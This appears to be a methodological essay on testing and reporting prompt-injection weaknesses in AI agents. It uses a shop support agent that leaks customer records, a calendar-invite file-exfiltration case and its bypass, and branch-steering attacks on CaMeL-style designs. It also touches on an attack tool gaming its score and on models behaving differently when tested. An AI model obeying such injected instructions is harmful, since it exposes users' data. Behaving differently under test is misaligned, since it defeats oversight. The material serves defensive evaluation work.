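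These rates don't predict what would happen to a deployed agent. The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and when attacking filters they gave the search the filter's confidence score, which the shop's attackers would not get. They tested whether the defences could be broken, leaving aside how much effort that would take. The filters did slow the search down. A typical successful search took 13 queries against the undefended Gemini agent and 46 against the one with PIGuard. The researchers still think filters are worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

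Before a vulnerability is considered closed, the person attacking the repair should have at least as much time as the person who found the weakness. If F-14 took three days to find, a two-hour attack on the filter shows little about whether the repair works. Someone should also read the successes an automated attacker reports, because such tools learn to raise their scores without carrying out a real attack. One of the researchers' automated attackers did this by repeating a phrase many times.

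### Ordinary tasks and regression tests

The shop also has to rerun its ordinary tasks, since an agent that has stopped opening attachments would pass every replay. With PIGuard or the Protect AI filter in place, the Gemini agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 74% to 39%. A repair that blocks so much ordinary work rarely lasts, because somebody will loosen it after the first week of complaints and reopen the finding without meaning to. The most informative ordinary tasks resemble the attack. For the shop's filter, these would include tickets in which a customer quotes a real message from staff or asks about a present that somebody else ordered.

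If the repair passes, the team keeps the original attack, its variants, and the adaptive attacker's closest attempts. Rerunning them after each change can reveal old weaknesses that have come back, but not new ones. Attacks that rarely succeed need many runs, and one that worked 3% of the time needs about a hundred after every update.

Some repairs can be checked with much less work. If the shop has restricted the lookup tool to the sender's own records, an ordinary program can call the tool directly with another customer's number and confirm that the tool rejects the request. This check doesn't involve the model, so there is no success rate to estimate. The team should still run a few complete attacks, in case the agent has some other way to reach the same records.

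### What different repairs justify saying

The shop could repair F-14 by switching to a better-trained model, adding the filter, or restricting the lookup tool. All three repairs might produce the same clean replays, but they support different claims.

Retraining a model lowers the rate at which attacks succeed. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.5 on simulated web pages containing prompt injections and rewarded it for refusing to comply with them. With that training and improved filters in its browser extension, an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment had a success rate of about 1%, which Anthropic said still represents meaningful risk. After a repair of this kind, the shop can report a particular attacker's success rates before and after, but it can't claim that the attack no longer works.

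A filter adds a layer that the attacker can also attack. So does a second model that reviews the agent's actions, or a sentence in the system prompt telling the agent to be careful. NVIDIA's red team found that such a sentence was the most common attempted fix, sometimes backed by a reviewing model, and that persuasion reliably defeated both. The shop can say that the filter stopped the attacks its testers tried within their budget, but that result no longer applies if someone switches the filter off.

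Removing a permission can rule out an outcome whatever the model does. If the lookup tool returns only the record of the customer who sent the ticket, no wording will make it return the other 79,999. The remaining doubt is about ordinary software, which engineers know how to check. For example, if the tool identifies the sender by the address written in the email, an attacker can forge a customer's address and ask for the reply to go elsewhere. The tester should try that attack before anyone records the outcome as ruled out.

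A later Comet finding shows that hard limits also need to be tested with variants of an attack. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes how a calendar invitation could make Comet read files on the user's computer and send them out. Zenity reported this on 22 October 2025, and Perplexity blocked the agent's access to local files in the browser's code. VPN Central's *Perplexity Comet flaw let a calendar invite steer the AI browser* reports that Zenity bypassed the first version of the block on 27 January 2026 by writing the file address in a different form. Perplexity patched that on 11 February, and Zenity confirmed the fix two days later. The bypass relied on a gap in a rule, which Perplexity could find and close. But the block doesn't stop Comet from obeying calendar invitations, so an attacker may still be able to use one for something other than accessing local files.

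### Separating the plan from the data

Some tools are useless without their permissions. A mail assistant, for example, has to be able to send mail. Designs that separate control from data try to rule out harmful outcomes while leaving the tools in place.

CaMeL, a 2025 design, uses two models. Suppose a user asks the mail assistant to find the notes from Monday's meeting and send a summary to Anna. The planning model sees only this request and a description of the tools. It writes a short program that finds the notes, has the second model summarise them, and sends the summary to Anna. The second model can't use any tools. Separate software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and can block tool calls that break a security policy. An instruction hidden in the notes might distort the summary, but it can't add a second email to the program, because the planning model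 finished the program before the second model read the notes.

Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar designs out of their agent tests because the attack was guaranteed to fail in most of the scenarios. They also warned that such designs suit only a limited set of tasks. For example, if a user tells the assistant to "do whatever Anna's email asks", the plan depends on text that the planning model isn't allowed to access.

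In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL with five models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, in which a central agent delegates work to specialised ones. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most of the failures came from having to commit to a plan too early. A CaMeL agent can only follow paths that are already in its program, so unlike an ordinary agent, it can't add a step when it turns out to need one halfway through.

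They also found that CaMeL's assumption that a request comes entirely from the user fails when agents call other agents. In their demonstration, three agents ran CaMeL. A central agent got job applicants' details from a database agent and asked a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database. Neither the central agent's planning model nor the database agent's was given that instruction, but the central agent's program pasted the summary containing it into the request to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it planned an extra step and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

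The researchers fixed this by giving agents a separate channel for passing data to each other, which the receiving agent's planning model can't read. On their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the separate channel. The channel lowered task completion on the maintenance benchmark by another 3.2 points.

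Those rates are weaker evidence than they look, because the attacks were fixed in advance and never succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL. The argument that a model can't obey text it never receives is stronger evidence, but it holds only if the software keeps the text away from the model. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's tracking can label a value as trusted even though untrusted data influenced it, and that their own version inherits the problem.

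Planning is harder for agents that operate a screen, because the plan has to allow for whatever might appear there. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write a program with many branches, such as one for closing a cookie notice if there is one. With five tries at each task, their agent kept up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. A single try at the same tasks succeeded 28% of the time. An attacker can't add steps to such a program, but a fake cookie notice can send the agent down a branch that is already there. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, and their attacks got past the checks they built against it.

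In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) found that branch steering succeeded 89.5% of the time against the plain two-model design. They then had the planner fix in advance which sites, tools and values each branch could use, with separate software enforcing those limits on network requests and tool calls. The success rate fell to 0%, and the agent kept 97% of the plain design's performance on ordinary tasks. They built both the defence and the benchmark, which counts an attack as successful when an action breaks the limits the defence is meant to enforce. The defence doesn't cover actions that neither cross the network nor call a tool. A closed finding that relies on this defence should therefore state the outcome the defence rules out, for example "the agent can't send a request to a site that the plan didn't allow".

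A team that copies one of these designs has to test its own version. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified gate on an agent's shell commands, based on CaMeL's principle of fixing the policy before reading untrusted data. The gate barely changed the attack success rate. The paper also tested its own version of Progent, a system that restricts what each tool may do, and found that it cut the usefulness of three of the four models measured by 64% to 75%. *INFUSE* limits these results to its own adaptations. The full CaMeL might have done much better, but a team using the simplified gate could not have justified closing a finding because the gate was based on CaMeL.

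### Statuses finer than open and closed

"Open" covers both an attack that nobody has touched and one that now works once in a thousand runs, and a person deciding on a release would want to tell them apart. Ordinary software has a standard vocabulary for this, called VEX. CISA's *Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2023), which experts from across the software industry drafted, gives a product one of four statuses for each vulnerability:

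- **Not affected:** the vulnerability doesn't affect the product, so nobody needs to do anything.
- **Affected:** it does, and the supplier recommends some action.
- **Fixed:** the product contains a fix.
- **Under investigation:** the supplier hasn't decided yet.

Status labels such as "fixed" work well when a vulnerability is a known piece of faulty code that a product either contains or doesn't, but they can't record how often an attack succeeds. "Fixed" also means only that the fix is in the product, so Perplexity could have used the label on 27 July, a day before Brave showed that the fix was incomplete.

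Six statuses would suit an agent better.

| Status | Meaning | Nearest VEX status |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced | The attack still works on the current version | Affected |
| Reduced | The attack works less often than before; the record gives both rates | Affected |
| Blocked by a safeguard | The model still obeys the attack, but a named safeguard stopped every attempt | Usually affected |
| Ruled out by design | The agent can't cause the outcome whatever the model produces, and testers found no way round the limit | Fixed |
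| Accepted | A named person chose to release the agent with the weakness in place | Affected |
| Not retested | The team has changed something, but nobody has attacked the new version | Under investigation, or fixed |

The entry for safeguards is "usually affected" because VEX has strict requirements for them. Under CISA's document, a supplier can call a product "not affected" because of built-in protection only if attackers can't subvert the protection, users can't disable it, and it completely prevents exploitation by known routes. A mail server rule might meet that standard, but a filter based on a language model seems unlikely to, given the results in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

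A finding counts as closed if the design rules it out. It can also count as closed if a safeguard blocks it, provided that an adaptive attacker has tried to get past the safeguard and failed, and the record includes the attacker's budget. The other four statuses count as open. "Accepted" is a decision rather than a test result, so the record should keep the last measured success rate next to it. Otherwise, a weakness that was exploited in 30% of runs will look the same a year later as one exploited in 1%.

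A closed finding covers only one weakness. CISA's *VEX Status Justification* (2023) cautions that its statuses concern specific known vulnerabilities, while many attackers chain several together to exploit a system. Once the shop's lookup tool is restricted and checks who sent the ticket, F-14 can be marked "ruled out by design". F-09 stays at "reproduced" because the model still follows instructions in tickets, and the next tool the shop connects to the agent might carry them out.

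## What can be concluded when attacks fail

Before releasing Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Anthropic tested it against attacks by professional red-teamers in 129 browser scenarios, with ten attempts in each. With the company's strongest safeguards on, every attempt failed. This result can only put an upper bound on how often such attacks succeed, and the bound depends on how many independent tests the 1,290 attempts amount to.

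The model ran in Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product that can operate a browser, with auto mode turned on. This setting combines prompt injection probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both. Anthropic chose scenarios in which the model would always see the attack, and a program checked whether each attack had worked.

### How high the success rate could still be

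The shop planned its replays from the formula (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail when each succeeds with probability *p*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest success rate that a clean result leaves plausible:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

When all *n* attacks in a test fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true success rate is close to 3 ÷ *n* for large *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were above this bound, fewer than 5% of such tests would end without a successful attack.

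For Opus 5, the bound is 2.3% if each scenario counts as one trial and 0.23% if each attempt does. The lower figure holds only if ten attempts in one scenario are as informative as one attempt in each of ten new scenarios.

Anthropic's results without safeguards show that attempts don't all have the same independent chance of success. About 48 attempts (3.70%) succeeded, all in just 11 scenarios. If every attempt had an independent 3.7% chance, attackers would have succeeded at least once in about 41 scenarios. Once an attack has failed a few times in a scenario, another failure there therefore adds little evidence.

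We can still conclude that if Anthropic made new scenarios in the same way, the same attackers, with ten attempts at each, would probably succeed in no more than 2.3% of them. The average success rate of a single attempt is also probably no more than 2.3%, because one attempt can't be more likely to succeed than a set of ten that includes it. This holds however strongly the attempts within a scenario are related.

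A standard correction for clustered samples gives a figure in between. It divides the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of attempts per scenario and *ρ* is the correlation between two attempts in the same scenario. Fitting a simple model to the 48 successes in 11 scenarios gives a *ρ* of about 0.6. The 1,290 attempts are then equivalent to about 200 independent ones, and the bound is 1.5%. But this assumes that successes cluster as they did in the test without safeguards. That can't be checked in a test with no successes, so 2.3% is the safer figure to quote.

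Anthropic also ran the 129 scenarios with the model's extended thinking turned off, and again no attack succeeded. The two runs don't count as 258 independent tests, because they used the same scenarios. Even 129 may be too high, since twenty scenarios that used the same trick on similar web pages would count as fewer than twenty independent tests. No bound on the attack success rate calculated from these tests accounts for attackers better than the ones in the test.

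The clean result is weaker evidence about auto mode than about the agent as a whole. Attackers broke only 11 scenarios without safeguards, so auto mode had to stop a working attack in roughly 11 cases. Zero failures in 11 trials is consistent with a failure rate as high as 24%. With Claude Mythos 5, attackers broke 71 scenarios without safeguards and none with auto mode, which lowers that upper bound to 4.1%. Both figures assume that the same scenarios would have broken again without auto mode. They are more relevant than the 2.3% to a team that wants to put similar safeguards around a weaker model, because the safeguards will have more attacks to stop.

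### When a few attacks succeed

In the same browser test with auto mode on, attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8, the previous model, in 1 of 129 scenarios, or 0.8%. One fewer success would have made the rate zero, and one more would have doubled it.

The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval shows how uncertain such a rate is. If *k* of *n* trials succeeded, the 95% interval runs from the rate at which *k* or more successes would occur 2.5% of the time to the rate at which *k* or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. The table gives this interval for three of Anthropic's results and for the shop's example of a tester who succeeded in 3 of 12 scenarios. Its last column gives a Bayesian alternative.

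| Test | Scenarios broken | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval | Bayesian 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, browser, auto mode | 1 of 129 | 0.8% | 0.02% to 4.2% | 0.2% to 4.2% |
| Opus 5, operating a screen | 1 of 14 | 7.1% | 0.2% to 33.9% | 1.7% to 31.9% |
| Opus 5, coding, with probes | 4 of 40 | 10% | 2.8% to 23.7% | 4.1% to 23.1% |
| The shop's agent | 3 of 12 | 25% | 5.5% to 57.2% | 9.1% to 53.8% |

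With auto mode on, one browser attack succeeded against Opus 4.8 and none against Opus 5, but the intervals are too wide to show that the newer model is safer. The shop's 25% failure rate could come from an agent that fails in anywhere from one in eighteen scenarios to more than half of them.

More trials narrow the interval only slowly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same interval for the rate at which a model gives a harmful reply to one fixed question. If 10 of 10,000 replies are harmful, the estimate is 0.1%, but the interval still runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

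A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution describing what the team believed about the rate before the test. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the conventional choice, a Beta distribution with parameters *α* and *β*. After *k* successes in *n* trials, Beta(*α*, *β*) becomes Beta(*α* + *k*, *β* + *n* − *k*). The table uses *α* = *β* = 1, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely beforehand.

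With that prior, Opus 5's clean browser test implies a 95% probability that the rate is below 2.3%. The number matches the earlier bound, but the Bayesian result is a probability for the rate itself, which is what most people want to know. The drawback is that it depends on the prior. Someone who expected a rate of around 10% might have started from Beta(2, 18), and would then put the limit at 3.2%.

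The choice of prior matters more in small tests. After 12 clean scenarios, the first prior gives a limit of 21% and the second gives 14%. A team that reports a Bayesian figure therefore has to report the prior too, so that readers can tell how much of the reassurance came from the test rather than the prior.

Feng and colleagues also use the Beta distribution to describe how the success rate varies across harmful requests. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the share of requests that would succeed at least once within 1,000 attempts. Their average error was under 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. The method could save a team a lot of testing, but it needs some successful attempts. If every attempt failed, the best-fitting success rate is zero, and the method predicts no successes for any number of attempts.

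The distribution can also have the wrong shape. A Beta distribution that matches Gray Swan's results for Claude Opus 4.5 after one and ten attempts predicts a success rate of about 85% after a hundred, but the reported rate was 63%. A team should therefore check the fit on its own data before relying on the prediction. This comparison isn't a fair test of Feng and colleagues' method, because they fit their model to 100 attempts per request.

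### From a success rate to a year of traffic

The expected number of successful attacks in production is the success rate multiplied by the number of attacks. Suppose the mail assistant had the same clean result as Opus 5. Its 10,000 users receive about a million messages a day. If one message in 100,000 carries a hidden instruction, the assistant reads 10 hostile messages a day, or 3,650 a year. At the 2.3% bound, up to 84 would succeed. At 0.23%, about 8 would, so a mistake about what counts as a trial changes the forecast tenfold.

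These are upper limits, and the true number could be zero. But clean tests alone will rarely lower the limit enough. To keep it below one expected successful attack a year, the team would need 3 ÷ *n* × 3,650 to be less than 1, which takes about 11,000 clean and independent scenarios.

Even a model that very rarely gives harmful replies can produce them regularly when traffic is heavy. Angell and colleagues give the example of a model that receives a million queries a day and has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply to each. On average it produces one harmful reply a day, and the chance of at least one on any given day is 63%.

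Multiplying the failure rate in a test by the volume of traffic estimates accidental failures well, because ordinary users don't go looking for requests that fail. Attackers look for those requests, so hostile traffic isn't a random sample of the attacks in a test.

An average success rate of 2.3% could mean that every hostile message works 2.3% of the time, or that 2.3% of hostile messages work every time and the rest never do. If an attacker picks a message at random and sends it to all 10,000 users, the expected number of hijacked assistants is 230 in both cases. In the first case, the attacker will hijack about 230. In the second, the attacker will probably hijack none, but has a 2.3% chance of hijacking all 10,000.

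In the second case, a sensible attacker who can open an account will test messages on their own mailbox until one works, and only then send it to everybody. The relevant success rate is then close to 100%, even though the average over all messages is still 2.3%.

Small changes in wording can make an attack much more likely to succeed, which helps an attacker who keeps trying. Angell and colleagues had a language model rewrite 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target. One rewrite raised the chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful reply from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. These were open requests to chat models rather than instructions hidden in an email, but a test that tries only one wording of each attack can still easily miss a much more effective one.

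A test can also overstate the danger. Anthropic made sure the model saw every attack, while a real agent may never open the hostile page. A forecast for production therefore needs assumptions about who will attack, how often, and whether attackers can practise. The team should state these assumptions next to the forecast, because they may affect it more than the test result does.

### Estimating what the testers haven't found

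Besides successes and failures, a test log shows whether the testers were still getting new kinds of results when they stopped. If the last hundred attempts all had the same kinds of results as earlier ones, more testing of the same kind will probably find little, but if several produced something new, the testers stopped too early.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) adapts a method from ecology to estimate what fuzzing has missed. Fuzzing is the automated testing of software on huge numbers of generated inputs. Ecologists who survey insects in a rainforest never catch every species, so they estimate what they missed from the species they caught only once. In fuzzing, each input corresponds to a captured insect, and what the software does with that input corresponds to the insect's species.

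The Good–Turing estimate gives the approximate chance that the next attempt will show a new attack technique. It is the number of techniques seen exactly once divided by the total number of attempts. Suppose the mail team's automated attacker has made 500 attempts, someone has labelled each one by technique, and 6 techniques appear exactly once. The estimated chance is 6 ÷ 500, or 1.2%, so the team can expect to wait about 83 attempts for a new technique.

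We can see why this works by removing one attempt at random from the log and checking whether its technique appears among the other 499. For 6 of the 500 attempts it does not, so each of those six would have been new to a tester who had seen only the others.

If technique *i* turns up with probability *pᵢ* on each attempt, the expected number of techniques seen exactly once in *n* attempts is the sum of *n pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹ over all techniques. Dividing by *n* gives the sum of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the average chance that an attempt shows a technique absent from *n* − 1 earlier ones. We can therefore estimate this chance by dividing the number of techniques seen exactly once by *n*, without knowing how many techniques exist or how common they are.

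*Besting Good–Turing* (2025) describes the Good–Turing estimate as a standard tool and cites a proof that it always performs nearly as well as an estimator with prior information about the true probabilities. It works best for rare items, which are the ones that matter here.

When no attack succeeds, the estimate depends on what the team labels, because it is calculated from the number of techniques seen exactly once. If the team labels only successful attacks, that number is zero, so the estimate is also zero and is useless. Böhme avoided this by labelling every input, whether or not it revealed a flaw.

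In one example, a fuzzer called AFL ran for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library that opens images. It never caused a crash, but Böhme could count the paths that inputs took through the code. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, that chance had fallen to about 0.8 in a million.

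Böhme treats the chance that the next input reveals a new path as an upper bound on the chance that it reveals a vulnerability, because a crash would have counted as new behaviour. The mail team could do something similar by recording how far each failed attack got, for example whether the assistant ignored the instruction, mentioned it to the user, or attempted a forbidden action that a safeguard blocked. A first successful attack would then count as a new kind of outcome.

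For that purpose, though, the earlier bound is often tighter. If all 500 attempts failed and were independent, 3 ÷ 500 limits the success rate to 0.6%, half the Good–Turing figure. The bound of 3 ÷ *n* is smaller than the Good–Turing estimate whenever more than three species have appeared only once. The Good–Turing estimate is more useful for deciding whether to continue testing.

Böhme's formula for that decision also uses the number of species seen exactly twice. If the mail team's log has three, about six techniques remain undiscovered, and another 500 attempts would reduce the chance of a new one from 1.2% to about 0.4%. The team can compare that gain with the cost of the attempts.

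### Whether the estimate can be trusted

*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) rejects this kind of reasoning. Spring argues against a related method, in which ecologists catch fish in a lake twice and count how many they caught both times. In security, two red teams could attack the same agent separately. If each team finds 10 vulnerabilities and 5 are the same, the method estimates 10 × 10 ÷ 5 = 20 in total.

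Spring objects that it often isn't obvious whether two crashes come from the same vulnerability, whereas a fish caught twice is easy to recognize. Spring also argues that program outputs don't meet the method's assumption that the first catch doesn't affect the second. In the example, two red teams that read the same articles would tend to find the same weaknesses, so their lists would overlap more and the estimated total would be too low.

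Both objections also apply to the Good–Turing estimate. An analyst who sorts the mail team's 500 attempts more finely might find 15 techniques that appear once instead of 6, which would raise the estimate from 1.2% to 3% although the assistant hadn't changed. The attempts also aren't independent if the attacker learns from them. A tester who finds a promising trick will try it again in other forms, so that technique soon stops being one that appeared only once. A tester told to try something new each time will produce many techniques that appear once.

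Spring also argues that no general procedure can list every vulnerability in an arbitrary program, because it would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable. Real computers have finite memory, but a program with 3.5 gigabytes of it has more possible states than anyone could check. Spring concludes that undiscovered vulnerabilities are effectively unlimited, and recommends patching quickly and building systems that can withstand flaws.

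The recommendation is sensible, but Spring's argument doesn't refute the Good–Turing estimate. Proving that no procedure can list every program's vulnerabilities doesn't prove that any particular program has many. The estimate is also only of the chance that the next attempt finds something new, which can be tiny even if an enormous number remain to be found. The argument is a stronger objection to estimates of how many remain, such as the six undiscovered techniques above, so the mail team would do better not to report that number.

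*Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) sets narrower limits on the estimate, which covers only vulnerabilities that the fuzzer can reach and the checking software can recognise. An Android fuzzer that can't simulate a low battery will never find a flaw that only a low battery triggers, however long it runs. The estimate therefore applies to an attacker with similar or fewer resources and a similar or less efficient fuzzer. For the mail team, 1.2% is the chance that this automated attacker will show a new technique on its next attempt, and it doesn't cover a person with a different idea.

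Böhme also acknowledges that fuzzers that learn from earlier inputs, such as AFL, break the independence assumption. The estimates in *STADS* were still reasonably accurate for AFL on six programs over a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing. It is unclear whether they would also be accurate for attacks on language models, since a person or a trained model can change strategy much more abruptly than AFL does.

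The mail team can check this on its own log by calculating the estimate after the first 250 attempts and using it to predict how many new techniques will appear in the next 250. If 5 techniques had appeared exactly once, the estimate would be 2%, and the team should expect about 5 new ones or slightly fewer. If 15 appeared instead, the attacker was learning or the labels were inconsistent, and the team should put little trust in the final estimate.

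### Forecasting from near misses

Two failed attacks can differ greatly in how likely they were to succeed. A model might have had a one-in-a-billion chance of obeying the first and a one-in-fifty chance of obeying the second, but a log that records only outcomes would show both as failures.

Angell and colleagues showed that an attack that fails once can succeed when it is repeated. They put 313 harmful requests to five small chat models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely reply to each request, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful reply. When they randomly sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply.

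Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict failures that a test would miss because it is too small. For each test query, they measure the probability, however small, that the model shows the unwanted behaviour. They then extrapolate how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of queries increases.

The trend comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods. Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed a given score falls roughly linearly as that score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to rarer queries.

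This means that the exponent of the probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose one test email in 100 has at least a 10⁻⁶ chance of hijacking the mail assistant, and one in 1,000 has at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has gone from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds. The method then predicts an exponent of about 2.7 for the worst email in 10,000, which is a 0.2% chance, and about 1.8 for the worst in 100,000, which is 1.7%. The team would have this warning even if all 1,000 test emails had failed to hijack the assistant.

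Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method on queries asking for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts were that close. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method's were too low 72% of the time.

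A factor of ten either way is wide enough that a forecast of 1% could mean a true rate anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. Even so, a team could use the forecast to judge whether to expect one hijacking a year or one a day. The method also assumes that queries in deployment will be of the same kinds as those in testing. Jones and colleagues studied attackers who don't adapt, and they acknowledge that real attackers may.

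The probabilities are also hard to measure. For most of their tests, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick but misses other ways of saying the same thing. Angell and colleagues instead use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful reply by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. This matched brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's internals, so a team that rents its model from a vendor can't use it.

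Other methods for measuring rare events can fail badly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) compares several on real data. One overestimated probabilities, most of all for the rarest events. Others search for inputs that trigger the event. These often found none and returned an estimate of zero, which may only mean that the search failed.

Two later studies tested forecasts of the worst case, with different results. Angell and colleagues split 7,725 rewritten requests at random, used 30% of them to forecast the worst case among the other 70%, and found the forecasts reliable. This was an easy test because the second group was little more than twice the size of the first. Each original request also had 25 rewrites, so most original requests probably had rewrites in both groups.

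Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested Jones and colleagues' forecasting method on toxic prompts that real users had sent to a chatbot. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The worst-case forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

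Forecasts made by extending a line fitted to a test's highest scores can be wrong for several reasons. Fitting a line to a few points introduces noise, and the highest scores may really follow a curve. The most serious cause of error for a security team is a rare kind of input that the test happens not to include. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts will probably contain no such prompt, while ten billion prompts in deployment will contain about a hundred. If the model's behaviour on common prompts is a poor guide to its behaviour on the rare kind, fitting the line differently can't fix the forecast.

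Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures follow the line more closely. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 and 60. A gentler version of the training reduced it by a factor of about 3 for the real toxic prompts. They tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than those behind most commercial agents.

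A team that can't retrain its model can at least look for kinds of input that its test leaves out. If none of the mail team's 1,000 test emails contained an image, the forecast applies only if nobody hides an instruction in an image that year.

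## Stating confidence in a security assessment

A summary such as "tested and secure" gives people who weren't there for the testing a verdict, meaning how secure the agent appears to be. It leaves out confidence, meaning how well the evidence supports that verdict.

### Four combinations of verdict and confidence

The shop could be highly confident that its agent was insecure once the tester reproduced F-14. That confidence depends little on how skilled the tester was or which parts of the agent they ignored, because anyone with the file can repeat the attack.

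Confidence in a bad verdict can also be low. Suppose a stranger sends the shop a screenshot of a similar leak, without the ticket that caused it, and nobody can reproduce it. The agent may have another weakness, but the screenshot may also come from an old version, or the model may have made up the address, so the shop has to investigate before it can repair anything.

A clean result from an afternoon's testing supports a favorable verdict, but with low confidence. Low confidence here means that the test would probably have come out clean even if the agent had a serious weakness, so the shop needs a better test rather than another filter. Readers sometimes mistakenly take it to mean that the agent is probably insecure.

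High confidence is hardest to justify when the verdict is good, and the shop can usually justify it only for a narrow claim. For example, after testing the restricted lookup tool directly, the shop can be highly confident that the tool won't give one customer's record to another, but still know very little about what else a hostile ticket could make the agent do. One assessment may therefore need several verdicts, each with its own level of confidence.

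### What raises or lowers confidence

When a test finds no serious weakness in an agent, confidence in that result should depend mostly on whether the test would have found one if it existed.

Failed attacks are evidence only about the parts of the agent that somebody attacked. Suppose the mail assistant reads text from message bodies, attachments, images, calendar invitations and its own memory, and the team has forbidden four outcomes, which makes 20 combinations of entry point and outcome. If 500 attempts covered only six of them, another 500 on the same six would leave the other 14 untested. The evaluation methodology of the Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for assessing the security of IT products, advises evaluators to try most of a product's interfaces at least once and directs them towards those that are complex, unusual or important for security.

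The attacker's skill and budget matter too, as the gap between Gray Swan's two automated attackers showed. A report that doesn't describe the attacker deserves little confidence, no matter how many attempts it lists.

People who built a safeguard tend to test the attacks they had in mind when they built it, and they often have a launch date to meet. Outsiders are less likely to have either problem, but they know less about the system, so the company should give them the system prompt and a list of the tools. Under the Common Criteria, independent evaluators can repeat a sample of the developer's tests and devise their own. If the results differ and the developer can't explain why, the evaluators may trust the developer's other results less and repeat more of the tests.

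Testers also have to attack the same agent that users will get. This is easy to get wrong. OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and revised the model's health scores on 22 September to correct a misconfigured evaluation. Even when every setting is correct, a model can behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI lists this problem, called evaluation awareness, among the limits of its alignment results.

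A clean result also depends on the program or person that decides whether an attack succeeded. If the checker misses half of the real successes, the highest plausible success rate after a clean test doubles. The shop can estimate how often its checker misses leaks by giving it 40 recorded ones. If the checker catches all 40, it probably misses no more than about 7% of leaks like those, although it might still miss a new kind. False alarms reduce confidence in a bad result.

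Confidence should also be lower if testers were still finding new attack techniques when testing stopped. Finding no more is encouraging, but it may only show that these particular testers had run out of ideas.

I wouldn't average these factors, because a strong one can't make up for one that has failed. Ten thousand attempts by excellent outside attackers provide little evidence if they targeted last month's version or if the checker ignored attachments.

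### Keeping likelihood apart from confidence

US intelligence analysts have a similar problem, since they often have to judge what will happen from incomplete evidence. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies, sets out their rules in *Analytic Standards* (2015), known as ICD 203.

An analyst first states how likely an event is, using a fixed scale: almost no chance (1–5%), very unlikely (5–20%), unlikely (20–45%), roughly even chance (45–55%), likely (55–80%), very likely (80–95%) or almost certain (95–99%). Confidence is a separate judgement, based on the reasoning and on the quantity and quality of the evidence. If the analyst gives a confidence level, it must go in a different sentence from the likelihood. The analyst must also identify important assumptions, explain what follows if they are wrong and, where appropriate,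 name developments that would change the judgement.

The mail team could write, "It is likely that a skilled outsider could make the assistant email a stranger within a month of trying. We have moderate confidence in this judgement because the testers came close twice but never completed the attack." A reader who saw only "moderate confidence that an attack is likely" might confuse the likelihood of an attack with the team's confidence in that judgement.

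The scale is better suited to describing how likely an event is than to reporting attack success rates. It has no term for anything below 1%, but a success rate of 0.1% would still matter for an assistant that reads thousands of hostile messages. The team should give success rates as numbers and reserve the scale's terms for events, such as another team breaking in.

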